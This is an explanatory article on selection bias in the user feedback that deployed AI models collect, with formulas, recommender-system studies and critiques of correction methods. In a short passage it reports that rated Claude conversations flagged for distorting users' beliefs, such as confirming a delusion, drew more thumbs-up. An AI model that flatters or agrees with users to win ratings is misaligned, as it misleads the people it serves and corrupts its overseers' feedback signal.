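# Selection effects in the feedback that deployed language-model assistants collect

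## What an assistant's logs record and what they leave out

Language-model assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests written in ordinary language. Their makers keep working on them after release, using deployment feedback, which is any signal about answer quality that comes from real users. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a vote between two answers. Engineers infer the rest, called implicit feedback, from user behavior such as asking for a new answer, rephrasing the question, saying thanks or leaving.

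Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that the companies behind most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. These data cost little, are plentiful and concern tasks that people really have. But they are not a designed sample, because the log contains only the tasks people chose to bring to the assistant and the ratings they chose to give. Companies that recommend films and music have faced this problem for much longer. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) trace the biases in that field to the use of observational rather than experimental data on user behavior. An analyst who ignores how the data were collected can get good results on the log but poor results with live users.

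### One message, from task to training set

Selection begins before logging does, because the company sees only the tasks that people thought worth bringing to the assistant, and only from people who still use the product. For example, a tenant whose landlord is stalling on returning her deposit could ask a friend, search the web or open a chatbot, and the log begins only if she opens the chatbot.

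A user asks an assistant for a firm letter about a tenancy problem. The logs record her prompt, but not how much tenancy law she knows, how much of a hurry she is in or what she would count as a good letter. The wording of the prompt adds another selection effect, since a lawyer with the same problem would have written a different prompt, received a different letter and judged it differently.

The model then samples an answer piece by piece, assigning probabilities to possible continuations and drawing one each time. It could have written many different letters, but the user reads only one, so the log can record the user's reaction only to that letter.

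After an assistant drafts a letter, the user may click thumbs up or thumbs down, regenerate the draft, ask for a shorter one, or copy it and close the window. This creates a selection effect because the user chooses whether to leave a judgment. A closed window is ambiguous, since people close it both when they are happy with the letter and when they give up.

The company's own rules also limit which conversations it uses for training. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI excludes Temporary Chats and, by default, data from business customers. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for Claude's consumer plans. Anthropic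 uses chats to improve its models if the user allows it, but excludes incognito chats. When a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with that user's other conversations.

These privacy rules also affect which conversations are available for training. When ChatGPT users have opted out, their new conversations can be used only if they give feedback on them, so the data available from this group depends on what prompts them to do so. Most work that people do under business accounts is also missing.

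### Notation and terms

Six symbols cover the tenant's case and every other.

- **X** is the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation.
- **U** is the hidden user state: the task behind the prompt, and the user's expertise, patience, standards and alternatives.
- **M** is the answer that the model gave.
- **Y** is true satisfaction, 1 if the user would honestly call the answer satisfactory and 0 if not.
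- **R** is the feedback indicator, 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 if not.
- **F** is the recorded rating, which exists only when R = 1.

A user's circumstances influence the prompt they write, and the model generates its reply from that prompt. The user's satisfaction depends on their circumstances, the prompt and the reply. Any of these, including satisfaction, can affect whether the user gives feedback. A full log contains the prompt and reply for every exchange and feedback for a few, but it never contains the user's circumstances or satisfaction.

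Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the plain average of an assistant's ratings estimates E[Y | R = 1], the mean satisfaction with answers that somebody rated. The company wants E[Y], the mean satisfaction with all answers.

An analyst can sometimes correct for missing ratings. Suppose people rate answers about programming more often than answers about cooking, but within each topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to be rated. The analyst can then average the ratings within each topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations. Statisticians call such ratings *missing at random*. The name is slightly confusing because the missing ratings do follow a pattern, but that pattern depends only on things the analyst can see. Ratings are *missing not at random* when the chance of recording a judgment depends on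 what the judgment would have been. If annoyed users click more readily than contented ones, for example, adjusting for topic does not remove the bias.

A deeper problem is that the log does not *identify* the share of users who were satisfied. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Suppose a log of 1,000 conversations contains 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Perhaps 500 users were satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both clicked 2 percent of the time. Or perhaps 900 were satisfied and about 1 percent of them clicked, while 10 percent of the 100 dissatisfied users did. Both accounts fit the log, and both would still fit if it were a million times larger with the same proportions. The overall response rate, the probability that a user gives feedback, is 2 percent in both. The accounts differ in the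 separate response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, which the log does not record. To choose between them, an analyst needs outside information, such as how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click than satisfied ones.

Companies want more from feedback than an average, of course. They want to train on it, and they often do so through a *reward model*, a second model that learns from feedback to score answers and whose scores then guide the assistant's training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual recipe. The data consist of a prompt X, two answers M and M′, and a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the recipe assumes that

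P(M preferred to M′) = σ(r(X, M) − r(X, M′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of winning. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Votes between answers to the same prompt also identify only the differences between those answers' scores. If every answer to one prompt scored five points higher, the predicted choices would not change, so we cannot determine from any number of votes whether those points belong there. Votes can establish that one letter to the landlord is better than another, but not that the assistant is better at letters than at tax questions.

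### Three limits known from recommender logs

**A log has no outcomes for items that were never shown.** The *logging policy* is the system whose choices produced the log. On a film site, this is the recommender that picked what each visitor saw. For an assistant, it is the deployed model together with its sampling settings. A company can use an old log to learn how a new policy would have done only if there is *overlap*, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of giving every answer the new policy might give. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) use the term "blind spots" for the places where overlap fails, and prove that collecting more data with the same logging policy does not remove them.

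One illustration scores outcomes from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60 percent of the bad policy's choices are items that the old system never showed, a standard learning method can select that policy even with an infinite log. The method sums reweighted outcomes from the log, so an item with no logged outcomes adds zero, which is the best possible score on this scale.

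People choose films by directors they like, and then they like the films. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain *confounding*, in which a hidden factor affects both what a person gets and how that person judges it. The ratings come from people already disposed to enjoy the film, so they are a poor guide to what anyone else would think of it. Analysts can correct for confounders they have measured, but no test on the data can show that they have measured them all.

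Users write their own prompts, which can confound the feedback an assistant collects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a user base of medical experts and laypeople. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A reward model trained on the pooled votes can then overestimate how much jargon pleases readers in general. If researchers assigned prompts at random, expertise would still affect users' preferences but not which answers they saw.

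Comparing feedback on different answers to the same prompt partly avoids confounding. The model's answer depends on the prompt, not on who sent it, so answers to word-for-word identical prompts differ only by chance if no stored history or choice of model is involved. But long prompts seldom recur, and a reward model has to learn across different prompts, which reintroduces the confounding.

As another remedy, Wang and colleagues propose inferring the hidden factor from the pattern of everything a user chose to watch. In their example, a woman watches mostly westerns but enjoyed two Korean dramas in a place where foreign films are hard to find. The two dramas should count for more than their number suggests because she had so little chance to see any. The method needs many choices by the same person, and Anthropic's feedback records lack these once the company has separated the feedback from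 the user's other conversations.

**People choose what to rate.** This limit is the hardest to measure because doing so requires ratings that people did not choose to give.

### The Yahoo! Music study

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses such ratings, collected from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, in August and September 2006. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played. 35,786 people joined the study through a link in the player. The main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the study's 1,000 songs in normal use.

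These listeners first answered questions about their habits, and 64.85 percent said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94 percent said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78 percent for songs they hate and 36.5 percent for songs they feel neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues later called this an apathy effect (*Recommender Systems*, 2011) and attributed it to the product's design. Rating was a listener's only control over the choice of songs, so listeners with strong feelings in either direction had a reason to rate. The researchers expect the bias to take a different form where the incentives differ. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product does less for the user, since a user who wants a different letter can ask for one.

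Each participant then rated ten songs drawn at random from the 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs they chose themselves. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), which reuses the Yahoo! data, reports that one star is the most common rating for self-chosen songs, followed by five stars, while ratings for random songs become less common with each additional star.

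By dividing the frequency of each self-chosen rating by its frequency among random songs, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be on record, given what it would have been:

| Rating the listener would give | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is on record | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion of a song was about sixteen times as likely to enter the database as a one-star opinion. People apparently didn't rate songs much differently in the survey. In roughly 1,700 cases, the same listener had rated the same song both in the survey and in the database, and the ratings agreed well.

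The percentages, however, reflect both which songs were played and which of those listeners chose to rate. Listeners steered their stations toward music they liked, so a song they would love was more likely both to be played and to be rated. People said they rate hated songs very often, yet hardly any one-star ratings were recorded, probably because hated songs seldom came on. The study also randomized songs rather than people, and its participants were volunteers.

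Ignoring this selection made predictions much worse. A model trained in the ordinary way on some 218,000 self-chosen ratings missed the ratings of random songs by 1.21 stars on average. A version that also used the five percentages, estimated from ten random ratings from each of 400 people, missed by 0.71. A third version learned the percentages from the self-chosen ratings along with everything else. It beat the ordinary model, but even with good starting guesses its error stayed well above 0.71.

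Worse, a company can't detect this problem from its log alone. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested several methods on both kinds of rating. The model that ignored the missing data predicted held-out self-chosen ratings better than the versions that allowed for it, but it did worse on ratings of random songs. A company that compared these methods on its own log would therefore have picked the model that was worse at predicting ratings of random songs.

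### From songs to answers

Each limit has a counterpart in an assistant.

| Limit | Recommender | Assistant | In the notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items never shown have no outcomes | Songs that the old system never played | Answers that the deployed model never gives, and every answer to a task that nobody brings | The logging policy gives M probability zero, or X never occurs |
| Hidden factors drive exposure and liking | A favorite director leads to both the viewing and the high rating | Expertise shapes the prompt, and so the answer, and also the user's taste | U affects X, and through it M, and also Y |
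| People choose what to rate | Listeners rate songs they love or hate | Users click a thumb on some answers and pass over the rest | R depends on Y |

The parallel with recommenders is incomplete because a recommender can choose at random from a list of 1,000 songs, while an assistant chooses from all possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a feedback data set covers a small subset of the possible pairs of prompt and answer, often with at most one user's judgment on each. Overlap in exact wording is therefore unachievable, and a reward model has to generalize from features such as length, tone and correctness. It can do that only if those features vary separately in the log. If work-related prompts always get formal answers, the log cannot show whether a professional would have liked an informal one.

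The other difference favors assistants. Engineers can run any model on a stored prompt, even years later, and get a new answer that an expert can check. The engineers of a radio service can also list what a new system would have played, but whether a song was a good choice depends almost entirely on the listener. Even with an assistant, though, engineers can't rerun the user's reaction. The tenant has already sent her letter or given up on it, and if she wrote back, she was replying to the old letter. A rerun produces a new M for the old X, but not the Y, R or F that would have gone with it.

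## Who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down

A company has only the reactions its users chose to record. It usually summarizes them as the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. That share depends on how many users were satisfied and on how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users each are to click a rating.

Let q be the true share of satisfactory answers. Let r+ be the response rate after a satisfactory answer and r− the response rate after an unsatisfactory one. If people click honestly, a fraction q r+ of all answers gets a thumbs-up and a fraction (1 − q) r− gets a thumbs-down, so

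share of positive ratings = q r+ / (q r+ + (1 − q) r−).

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 80 percent of them satisfy the user. If 1 percent of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4 percent of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the 8,000 satisfying answers receive 80 thumbs-up and the other 2,000 receive 80 thumbs-down. The dashboard then shows 50 percent approval.

As with the earlier log of 1,000 conversations, a much worse assistant could produce the same dashboard. If q were 50 percent and everyone clicked 1.6 percent of the time, there would again be 80 thumbs of each kind. Without assumptions about who clicks, we can conclude from the log only that at least 80 users were satisfied and at least 80 were not. The other 9,840 might all have been dissatisfied, which would put q at 0.8 percent, or all satisfied, which would put it at 99.2 percent. The width of this range equals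 the share of answers that nobody rated.

Rearranging the formula shows what an analyst would need to know:

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (r− / r+).

Only the ratio of the two response rates matters, not their level. For a dashboard at 50 percent, the true share of satisfactory answers would be:

| r− / r+ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True q | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

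Companies often care less about the level than about whether a new version of the model beats the old one. If the ratio stays fixed, the share of thumbs-up moves in the right direction, though not by the right amount. With a ratio of 4, raising q from 80 to 90 percent lifts the share from 50 to 69 percent. But the ratio can also change, perhaps because a redesigned menu makes it easier to complain. If q rises from 80 to 85 percent while the ratio climbs from 4 to 6, the share falls from 50 to 49 percent, and the better model looks slightly worse.

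### How few answers get a rating

Published response rates are low. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant built into an editor that Google's developers use. They randomly sampled 372 developers from those who had made more than ten requests between March 10 and May 11, 2025. These developers had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns, and they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6 percent. About 120 conversations, or 2 percent, contained a rating. With only about 200 ratings among 372 developers, well over a third of the developers must have rated nothing in the nine weeks. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's lack of motivation to interrupt their work and grade their tools.

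Users of Meta AI, Meta's consumer chatbot, can leave a heart on a message by holding a finger on it and then selecting the heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. A tenant who gets a sound letter about her deposit has little reason to leave a heart, though she might leave one for a birthday poem.

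Hearts are also harder to interpret than thumbs. A count of hearts estimates only the product q r+, and users who don't leave a heart may have disliked the answer or just not felt like reacting. If the rate of hearts goes up, the answers may have improved, or users may have asked for more birthday poems and less help with landlords. Meta nevertheless trained models on these hearts, with results discussed later.

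People report clicking far more often than the 0.6 percent figure suggests. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76 percent said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. More than half of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things, partly because a single visit to ChatGPT can contain many answers. The sample may also favor people who give feedback, because the survey recruited some respondents through forums for keen ChatGPT users, and the rest first answered screening questions about whether they gave feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu treat the sample as exploratory.

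The survey is more useful as tentative evidence of who the raters are. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumb, although the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing that they could (34.6 percent). For those who did not know, r+ and r− are both zero regardless of answer quality.

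Differences between groups of users can bias the ratings even if, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. Suppose half of all answers go to daily users, who find 90 percent of them satisfactory and rate 2 percent. The other half go to occasional users, who find 60 percent satisfactory and rate 0.5 percent. The true share of satisfactory answers is 75 percent, but 84 percent of the ratings are positive, because daily users are satisfied more often and also rate more often.

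### Whether complaints or praise dominate

Many analysts assume that most people who rate an assistant are complaining. Morandi and Viswanathan start from the premise that users leave a rating either because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. They cite an earlier disclosure, which Morandi co-wrote, about a deployed assistant whose ratings implied a quality of 34 percent when the "recovered" quality was 83 percent. The 83 percent figure is itself an estimate, so the comparison doesn't establish the direction of the bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, suggests more cautiously that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones.

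Evidence from customer service, by contrast, suggests that dissatisfied customers are a minority of those who leave ratings. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) analyzed about 167,000 text chats between Samsung customers and human agents. After each chat, the customer saw a survey with five options, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. Only 16.2 percent answered it, and about 20 percent of those chose one of the two dissatisfied options.

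The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to predict dissatisfaction from the words that customers and agents typed and the pauses between their messages. When they ran it on the unrated chats, which were the majority, it classified 54.5 percent of those customers as dissatisfied.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that 49 percent of all customers were dissatisfied, and that satisfied customers were nearly four times as likely to answer the survey (about 25 percent versus 7 percent). In the notation above, r−/r+ would be about 0.27. Park and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some customers just leave after a bad experience.

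The network made many mistakes, which makes its figures less reliable. It was right 81 percent of the time on a test set in which the researchers had made dissatisfied and other chats about equally common, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the customers who were not dissatisfied. These errors alone cannot explain why it flagged more than half of the silent customers as dissatisfied. If those customers had been just like the raters, a network with the same error rates would have flagged about a third of them.

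A larger worry is that the network learned only from people who answered the survey. Applying it to everyone else assumes that the same words and pauses signal the same mood in both groups, so that ratings are missing at random given the text. But people who answered the survey had, almost by definition, stayed to the end. If someone leaves without saying thanks as soon as the phone works again, their chat might look much like that of someone who gave up.

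Park and colleagues checked the network's predictions by having three people read 100 of the unrated chats and judge whether each customer was dissatisfied. Agreement between the network and their majority verdict was modest (kappa = 0.296, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The readers did not agree very well with one another either (kappa = 0.508). The researchers concede that the predictions for unrated chats need more validation.

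The setting is also different. Samsung's customers talked to a person and were all asked for a rating at the end, whereas an assistant's user has to notice a small button and decide to press it. So the study does not establish that praise dominates an assistant's ratings. But it is unsafe to assume that complaints dominate, given this study and the records of Yahoo!'s radio service, which were heavily tilted toward songs that listeners loved.

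The mix of raters can also shift over time within one product. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The study used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats. A language model flagged those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. The flagged share grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025.

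*Who's in Charge?* offers several explanations, one of which is that the raters changed. As models improve, fewer people click because of a plain failure, so every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of those rated. Suppose users rate 100 plain failures and 5 flagged conversations in one month. If the failures halve and nothing else changes, the flagged share rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. The study could not separate this effect from a real change in how people use Claude.

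Flagged conversations also had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general. This may well be because people like being agreed with. But the comparison covers only rated conversations, so under the formula the higher share could also arise because satisfied users click more readily after an intense personal conversation than after a bug fix.

### Weighting ratings by topic

Post-stratification, the weighting that corrects for programming and cooking questions, can remove some of this bias because it works with any grouping the company can observe. For the daily and occasional users, it gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%, which is the correct figure.

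*Inverse-probability weighting* is a closely related method. It weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, so a rating from a group that rarely clicks represents many silent users. This recovers the true average if the probabilities are right, but the right probabilities are r+ and r−, which nobody knows.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how well such corrections work. No real log records whether every answer was satisfactory, so they built one that did. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four model answers each, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7, as 62.5 percent of the 20,000 answers did. They then used software to sort the prompts by meaning into 18 topics, and dropped the nearly half for which it found no topic.

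In each topic, simulated users rated between 2 and 12 percent of satisfactory answers, with the exact rate drawn at random. They rated unsatisfactory answers more often, by a factor of up to ten that also varied by topic. Every rating was honest. Overall, 16.7 percent of answers got a rating, more than twenty-five times the rate in Cider Chat, so the methods had far more feedback than most companies would have.

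The plain average of the ratings was 26 percent, 36 points below the true satisfaction rate. Inverse-probability weighting raised it to 38 percent. Published totals from the simulation imply that satisfied users clicked about 7 percent of the time and dissatisfied users about 33 percent, so a correct weighting would have counted each thumbs-up about 14 times and each thumbs-down about 3 times. The experiment instead used each topic's overall response rate, because an analyst can observe that. This gives every rating within a topic the same weight, which amounts to post-stratification by topic. It corrected for the overrepresentation of topics where many angry users had left ratings, but not for the imbalance between satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic.

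### Two counts and three unknowns

The imbalance within a topic is out of reach for a simple algebraic reason. For each topic, a company knows how many answers the assistant gave and has two counts of ratings, one of thumbs-up and one of thumbs-down. Write these counts as fractions of all answers in the topic, a and b. Then

a = q r+ and b = (1 − q) r−.

There are two equations and three unknowns. Pick any q between a and 1 − b, set r+ = a/q and r− = b/(1 − q), and the result fits the log perfectly. In the simulation as a whole, a was about 4.4 percent and b about 12.3 percent. All of these would produce those numbers:

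| True q | r+ | r− |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| 62.5% (the actual value) | 7.0% | 32.9% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 61.7% |

Adding topics doesn't help, because each one adds two counts and three unknowns, so 18 topics give 36 counts and 54 unknowns. Estimating the unknowns therefore requires an assumption about the response rates, and Morandi and Viswanathan tried several in Bayesian models. These models start from a *prior*, a spread of values considered plausible in advance, and narrow it using the data. Each interval below is the range that has 95 percent probability under the model.

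| Assumption about response rates | Estimate of q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and unhappy users click equally often within a topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| r+ and r− differ, but each is the same in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| r+ and r− differ and vary by topic, with weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| r+ and r− differ and vary by topic, with informed priors | 55% | 38–72% |

The true value was 62.5 percent, and only the last interval contains it. The two narrowest intervals are both badly wrong. Each comes from a model that used a false assumption to reduce the number of unknowns, which made the interval much narrower.

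The company also cannot pick the right model by checking which one best predicts held-out feedback. The first and last models in the table were practically tied on that measure, although their estimates of q are 18 points apart. The two models differ in their assumptions about users who left no rating, so no number of ratings can distinguish them. The same problem appeared in the Yahoo! data, which came from real listeners.

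The researchers used informative priors for only two quantities. They centered the prior for r+ on 7 percent, with most of the weight between about 4 and 11 percent, and the prior for r−/r+ on 2.5, with most of the weight between about 1.4 and 4.6. They put no informative prior on q, and they present this as the method's main virtue, since the priors give the model information about how people click but none about how good the answers are.

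The researchers then reran the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the interval contained the true value of 62.5 percent every time. This test was easy to pass because the answers and the true value stayed the same in every run. An analyst who ignored the data and always wrote "38 to 72 percent" would also have been right all 50 times. A harder test would have varied the quality of the answers and checked whether the estimates followed.

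The researchers varied how strongly dissatisfaction drove clicking. The informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the plain average was off by as much as 43. But when dissatisfaction had no effect on clicking, the informed model was off by 12.5 points because its prior assumed that dissatisfied users click more. Simple weighting by topic was off by 0.2.

### Can a dashboard supply the priors?

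So everything depends on where the priors come from. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that any operator can read them off a feedback dashboard, with no need for anyone to judge the answers. If that were true it would solve the problem, but a dashboard doesn't show r+ or r−/r+. It shows a and b, and their ratio is

b / a = (r− / r+) × (1 − q) / q.

In the simulation, there were 2.8 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, but dissatisfied users were about 4.7 times as likely to click as satisfied users. The operator needs to know q to calculate the second number from the first.

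The researchers recognize this difficulty and suggest assuming, for calibration, that q is about one half. Then r+ is twice the thumbs-up rate, and r−/r+ is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In their example, 5 percent of answers get a thumbs-up and 10 percent get a thumbs-down, so the operator centers the priors on r+ = 10% and r−/r+ = 2.

Putting those values back into the equations gives q = 50 percent, because the thumbs-up rate of 5 percent equals q times 10 percent. If the dashboard had shown 10 percent thumbs-up and 5 percent thumbs-down, the shortcut would have given r+ = 20 percent and r−/r+ = 0.5, and q would again be 50 percent. The shortcut assumes that q is 50 percent, so it returns that figure for every possible dashboard. The prior widths add some uncertainty around the figure, but the prior centers give no information about the assistant.

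The researchers also argue that the assumption hardly matters, because the priors are wide enough to cover any q from 30 to 70 percent, which they consider a wider range than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the deployed system they cite at the start of their paper had an estimated quality of 83 percent, which is outside that range. The method was also supposed to work without information about quality, and a belief that q lies between 30 and 70 percent is information about quality.

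The experiment reached 55 percent rather than 50 because it relied on two priors instead of using the shortcut on its own dashboard. The prior for r+ was centered on 7 percent, which was also the simulator's average, since it drew r+ evenly between 2 and 12 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they calibrated this value on the simulator. It gave the model nearly the right answer to the hardest part of the question. Dividing the thumbs-up rate of 4.4 percent by 7 percent gives 62 percent, almost exactly the true value. The other prior, a ratio of 2.5, implies a q of about 47 percent on the same data, and the published estimate lies between the two.

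A real operator has no simulator to consult. If the prior for r+ had been centered on 5 percent, the same division would have given 87 percent, and at 10 percent it would have given 44. The default also can't be applied to a product where people click less. In Cider Chat only 0.6 percent of turns got any rating, so an r+ of 7 percent would mean that developers were satisfied less than 9 percent of the time, even if every rating were a thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan tell operators to recalibrate for each product, but recalibration also requires q, which operators don't have.

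Another weakness of the prior on the ratio is that it assumes dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback. In the Samsung survey, about 80 percent of the customers who responded were not dissatisfied. Correcting this with a ratio of 2.5 would raise the figure for all customers to 91 percent, while the neural network's estimate based on the unrated chats lowers it to 51 percent. The two corrections go in opposite directions and end up 40 points apart, and the ratings provide no evidence for one over the other.

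A sample of conversations chosen without regard to whether anyone rated them would help. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a sample as a check on their method, but it could provide much of what the method is meant to estimate. If experts judged 400 randomly drawn conversations and found 80 percent satisfactory, the sampling error would be about 4 points either way, without any priors. The company could then work backward to r+ and r− and use them until the buttons, the users or the model changed. But users may disagree with experts, as when a tenant dislikes a letter that a housing lawyer would approve. The company could instead ask users at randomly chosen moments, if enough of them would answer.

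## Asking users for ratings instead of waiting for them

Feedback is *unsolicited* when it comes from something like a thumbs-up button that is always on the screen, which users click if and when they choose. *Solicited* feedback is feedback the product requests, such as through a pop-up question or a survey during a session. Some users never notice the button, but a company that asks at randomly chosen moments knows who had the chance to answer.

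ChatGPT both waits for ratings and asks for them. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* tells users to press thumbs down when an answer is unrelated to their question, but they have to remember to do it. ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers. Google's AI Studio does the same, according to Google's *Feedback policies*. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company looks at thumbs ratings and these preferences together when it tests a new model on a small number of users. The ratings and preferences can disagree simply because different people supplied them.

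Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the response, even if it is "Dismiss", and no part of the conversation. Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, which it uploads only if the user says yes. Anthropic does not train models on the ratings or these transcripts. Anthropic can therefore look for the reasons behind a rating only in the sessions of users who agreed to share their transcripts.

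According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the survey appears in each eligible session with a fixed probability that Anthropic sets remotely. On some cloud platforms the default is 0.5 percent, so showing the survey 10,000 times would take about two million eligible sessions.

### What random timing buys

Suppose a company asks for a rating in 10,000 randomly chosen sessions. Users answer in 2,000 of them (20 percent), and 1,400 of the answers (70 percent) are positive. The true share of satisfactory sessions could be anywhere from 14 percent, if the users in the other 8,000 sessions were all dissatisfied, to 94 percent, if they were all satisfied.

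In general, if a share s of the people asked give an honest answer and a share p of the answers are positive, the true share q satisfies

s p ≤ q ≤ s p + (1 − s).

As with the thumbs, the width of the range is the share of missing answers, here 1 − s. With 70 percent of answers positive throughout, the range narrows like this:

| Response rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
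| Lowest possible q | 14% | 28% | 42% | 56% | 66.5% |
| Highest possible q | 94% | 88% | 82% | 76% | 71.5% |

Sending more requests would not by itself narrow the range, so it is better to ask fewer people and try harder to get an answer from each. With 500 sessions and an 80 percent response rate, the range would be 56 to 76 percent, or about 52 to 80 percent after allowing for sampling error.

A company can narrow the range for q if it is willing to assume something about the people who didn't answer. The ratio r−/r+ from the thumbs formula applies here too, but r+ and r− are now the chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users answer when asked. If dissatisfied users are between half and twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones, then q in the first example lies between 54 and 82 percent. This limit on the ratio is still an assumption, but it is easier to defend for a survey shown to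 everybody than for a button that users have to look for.

Response rates can reach 80 percent. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) reports on seven students who used a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of 350 turns from one to five stars. The average over all 350 turns must fall within a range 0.8 stars wide, whatever ratings the other 70 would have received. Ozolcer and Bae did not randomize requests for ratings, but they corrected for the unrated turns with a model that predicted which turns would be rated. This correction works if ratings are missing at random given the model's inputs. But the students had all agreed to take part in a study, so the log may leave out people who dislike giving feedback.

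Random timing also provides no information about sessions in which the request could never appear. Claude Code users can switch the survey off, and the blog post *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code* explains how, for people who don't want it popping up while they work. Turning off telemetry also disables the survey. If the request could never appear in 10 percent of sessions, the range for all sessions would widen from 14–94 percent to about 13–95 percent.

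Organizations can also set the probability that the survey appears. A team that sets it to 100 percent will see the survey 200 times as often as a team at 0.5 percent. To weight the two teams correctly, an analyst needs to know which probability applied to each rating, but the survey records only the rating.

If a company knows how likely each question was to trigger a request for a rating, it can easily correct for unequal chances. Kapa's *User satisfaction* describes a survey for an assistant that companies embed in their websites. Each question has a 4 percent chance of bringing up the survey, and a user who sees it can't get another for 30 days. A hundred people who ask one question each will see four surveys on average, but one person who asks a hundred questions in a month will see at most one. The plain average therefore gives the frequent user's questions about a quarter of the weight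 they should have. For a user who starts out eligible, the chance that the survey follows question number k within the month is 0.04 × 0.96^(k−1). Weighting each rating by the inverse of that chance corrects for the unequal chances, but not for bias from users who decline to answer.

### Making some requests harder to ignore

A company can vary its request for ratings at random to learn about some of the people who refuse. It might show half of its users a plain question and the other half a larger box or an offer of a small reward. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally satisfied before the question appears.

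Suppose 20 percent of users answer the plain request, and 70 percent of their answers are positive. The prominent request gets answers from 40 percent, and 65 percent are positive. As shares of everyone asked, the results are:

| Request | Positive | Negative | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| Prominent | 26% | 14% | 60% |

For every 100 users, the prominent request drew ratings from 20 more than the plain survey did, 12 of them positive and 8 negative. So 60 percent of these reluctant users were satisfied, compared with 70 percent of those who answered the plain survey, which means the plain survey probably overstated satisfaction.

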